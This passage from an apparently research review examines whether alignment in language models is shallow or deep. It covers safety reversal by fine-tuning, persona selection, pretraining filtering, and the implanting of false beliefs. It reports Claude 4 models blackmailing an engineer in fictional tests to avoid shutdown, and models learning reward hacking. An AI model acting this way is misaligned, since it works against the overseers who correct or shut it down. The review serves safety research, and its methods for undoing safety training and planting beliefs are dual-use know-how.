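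The theorem assumes a model trained on all the data together, whereas developers train on one set after another, so the experiments are stronger evidence. In one, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints while fine-tuning a base model. They then trained later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The later checkpoints had also seen more of the fine-tuning data, which could have lowered their loss on any answers of this kind.

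In the other experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer but ended up less safe. Safety initially dropped more steeply in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts this account and describes stronger alignment as a larger departure from a stable state, and one that is more easily reversed.

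That claim goes further than the experiment supports. The models learned unsafe behavior from the unsafe examples, so the drop could be ordinary learning. Training on data unrelated to safety would better test whether models drift back by themselves.

### Selecting one character from many

The persona selection model starts from the same fact, that pretraining dwarfs post-training, and reaches a different conclusion. Marks and colleagues suggest asking, for each training example, what sort of character would give answer $y$ to input $x$. Training then shifts the model toward such characters, much as evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses:

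$$\frac{P(c \mid x, y)}{P(c' \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(c)}{P(c')} \cdot \frac{P(y \mid x, c)}{P(y \mid x, c')}$$

Suppose a base model considers 1,024 characters equally likely to be the Assistant, and each training example is twice as likely to come from the intended character as from any other. After ten examples the intended character has a probability of about 50%, and after twenty, 99.9%. Each example provides one bit of evidence, so twenty bits are enough to identify the character. The model can then use everything it learned about that character in pretraining, including how the character would behave in situations the examples never mention.

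Marks and colleagues think this strict version, in which fine-tuning only reweights characters, is probably too strong, but they cite several findings that support the general idea. Features that researchers identify in a base model usually still work after post-training. A feature that controls emergent misalignment in GPT-4o is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. And when the experimenters started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a cliché of writing about dangerous AI that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. Nadaf's persona subspace, which could make a model misaligned without any harmful training, also supports the general idea.

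One of their own experiments fits this account less well, because it shows that post-training changed more than what the model writes as the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model prefers and one it tends to avoid. Although the model was writing the user's words, it gave the preferred outcome a probability of 88% and the other 1%. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically stayed near 50%.

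Marks and colleagues also accept that post-training can teach models new capabilities. They cite small models that seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning, and expect larger post-training runs to leave more room for such learning. Their impression is that the persona account predicted behavior no worse in 2025 than before, even though post-training grew substantially that year, but they offer no measurement of this. The philosophers Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use the account in *Where is the Mind?* to ask whether a mind associated with a language model, if there is one, would belong to the model, a conversation or a persona.

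### Where the two views disagree

Both views predict small budgets. It takes little to make refusals more likely at the start of an answer, and little to pick a character. Both can also accommodate the finding of Vergara-Browne and colleagues that post-training greatly shortens the program a model needs to do a task well. Other observations have to decide between them:

| Observation | If alignment is a thin layer that drifts back | If training selected a stable character |
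|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unrelated data | Behavior moves toward the base model's | Behavior mostly stays the same |
| Unfamiliar situations | The model falls back on pretraining | The character's traits carry over |
| Cost of reversal | Far less information than installation took | About as much information as installation took |

Safety training looks easy to reverse. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps. At 64 examples per step, that is about four passes through the data. The model's developer had used far more data for safety training.

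Counting examples is misleading, though, because one harmful answer can be much stronger evidence about a character than one safe answer. Suppose a careful character answers a dangerous request one time in 1,000 and a reckless character answers it half the time. A refusal is then about twice as likely to come from the careful character, which is one bit of evidence. A harmful answer is 500 times as likely to come from the reckless one, which is about nine bits. One harmful example would therefore cancel about nine refusals even if the model updated correctly on all the evidence. A fair comparison would use the same model and measure how much information it absorbs when trained in each direction, for example with excess description length.

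The best evidence on unfamiliar situations comes from Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without software tools. They think the model read the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in such stories.

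This is the fallback that the drift account predicts. But Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that training had tied good behavior to one character. Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of further training on the same model:

| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI acts well | 30 million | 15% |
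| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data resembled the test least, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Yet it worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that resembled the test, and it gave the best result on a broader automated assessment. One would expect a small, dissimilar dataset to have such broad effects if training had selected or refined a character. The content of the data mattered more than the amount. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped having Claude rewrite the advice to match Anthropic's written principles, misaligned actions rose to 19%.

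They also trained models on documents about those principles and on stories about admirable AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behavior, which weakens the evidence of stability. The new character was also not fully in place, because the models gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think.

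### Filtering knowledge out of pretraining

Developers can also change what is latent in a model by filtering its pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about biology that could help someone cause harm. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and in one version a classifier then reviewed some of them. The stricter version dropped everything the keywords flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

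The filtered models did about as well as the ordinary one on unrelated subjects. On questions about the removed material, they scored at chance when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models were still substantially resistant to this training after 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards added in post-training had typically failed within several hundred.

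The contrast was even clearer when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on unrelated text from Wikipedia. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful material, quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. Circuit breaking had left the knowledge in place, so almost any training could expose it, whereas an attacker had to teach the filtered models the material.

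Pairs of models like these would also be ideal for testing minimum budgets, since they share an architecture but differ in knowledge. The published curves average two full fine-tuning runs with two LoRA runs, so they don't show whether the size of the update mattered.

Filtered models could still use an answer contained in a passage in the prompt. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original set of four-option questions, so O'Brien and colleagues used subsets meant to remove such shortcuts. They also tried adding documents with false biology, which didn't reliably help and often raised the filtered models' scores.

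### Putting aligned AI into pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to dispositions. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text and a second on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, where the AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. They then had the models choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios.

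| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The documents covered each scenario in the first column thousands of times, so the held-out scenarios are the better test. The drop from 40% to 6% shows that the effect spread beyond the situations in the documents.

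Tice and colleagues take the results as evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse. The scores of 40% to 51% for the ordinary model and the one trained on added stories about misaligned AIs are weak support for this, because a model that ignored the content of the two options would choose the misaligned one half the time. These two models may have had little preference either way. The effect of the aligned documents is far too large to explain this way.

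All four models then went through the same post-training, which included 2.15 million conversations. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Its advantage also lasted through further training on harmless data, as we would expect of a stable character. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well as adding them throughout (15.2% against 13.2% after post-training).

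Such a model already makes the aligned choice nine times out of ten, so post-training has little left to add and even a tiny adapter might be enough. The minimum budget would be low because pretraining had instilled good behavior deeply, whereas people usually take a low budget as a sign that alignment is shallow.

The gains came with an average drop of 2 to 4 points across seven ability tests. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, tested stated choices rather than actions, and didn't use reinforcement learning. Pretraining on good examples didn't protect models against emergent misalignment. After post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs was better aligned than the ordinary one, perhaps because clear examples of bad behavior gave post-training something to target. So what is latent in a base model doesn't determine how the finished assistant will behave.

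### How deeply models believe implanted facts

Facts offer a more direct way to study depth, because researchers can install one and then try to dislodge it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model uses an implanted fact in related tasks, keeps it under challenge, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, in three ways: stating the fact in the prompt, editing the weights directly with a method related to ROME, and training a LoRA adapter on 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

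The prompted models used the facts but often gave them up when challenged. Direct editing mostly failed even to spread a fact to related questions. The models trained on documents applied the facts to related questions and kept them when challenged. One that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F applied this when it wrote software for an oven, and such models defended their beliefs through several rounds of argument with another model. A LoRA adapter can therefore install a belief that applies widely and strongly resists argument, even though the central fact takes only a few bits to state. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a key reason the beliefs spread.

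Implanted falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge stayed brittle. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text. A classifier trained on the model's activations could usually tell even less absurd falsehoods from true statements. It failed only on the most plausible falsehoods, such as invented recent events.

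Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept any statement inside a special tag. It answered simple questions about facts it had not seen in training as if those facts were true, without citing the prompt, 65% of the time after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model did so 9% of the time. Each new fact needs no further change to the weights, so its minimum parameter budget is zero. However, the model abandoned these beliefs under pressure more easily than beliefs installed by separate training.

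A belief can also pass such tests and still have little influence on what a model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that present reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as acceptable. The models' answers then described reward hacking favorably. If the models had fully absorbed the idea, learning to reward hack should not have made them see themselves as bad. But it still made them broadly misaligned, unless the training prompts described the behavior as acceptable. Jose and Stastny found that documents could predictably steer later learning by creating a new association but not by overriding an old one, at least at the scales tested.
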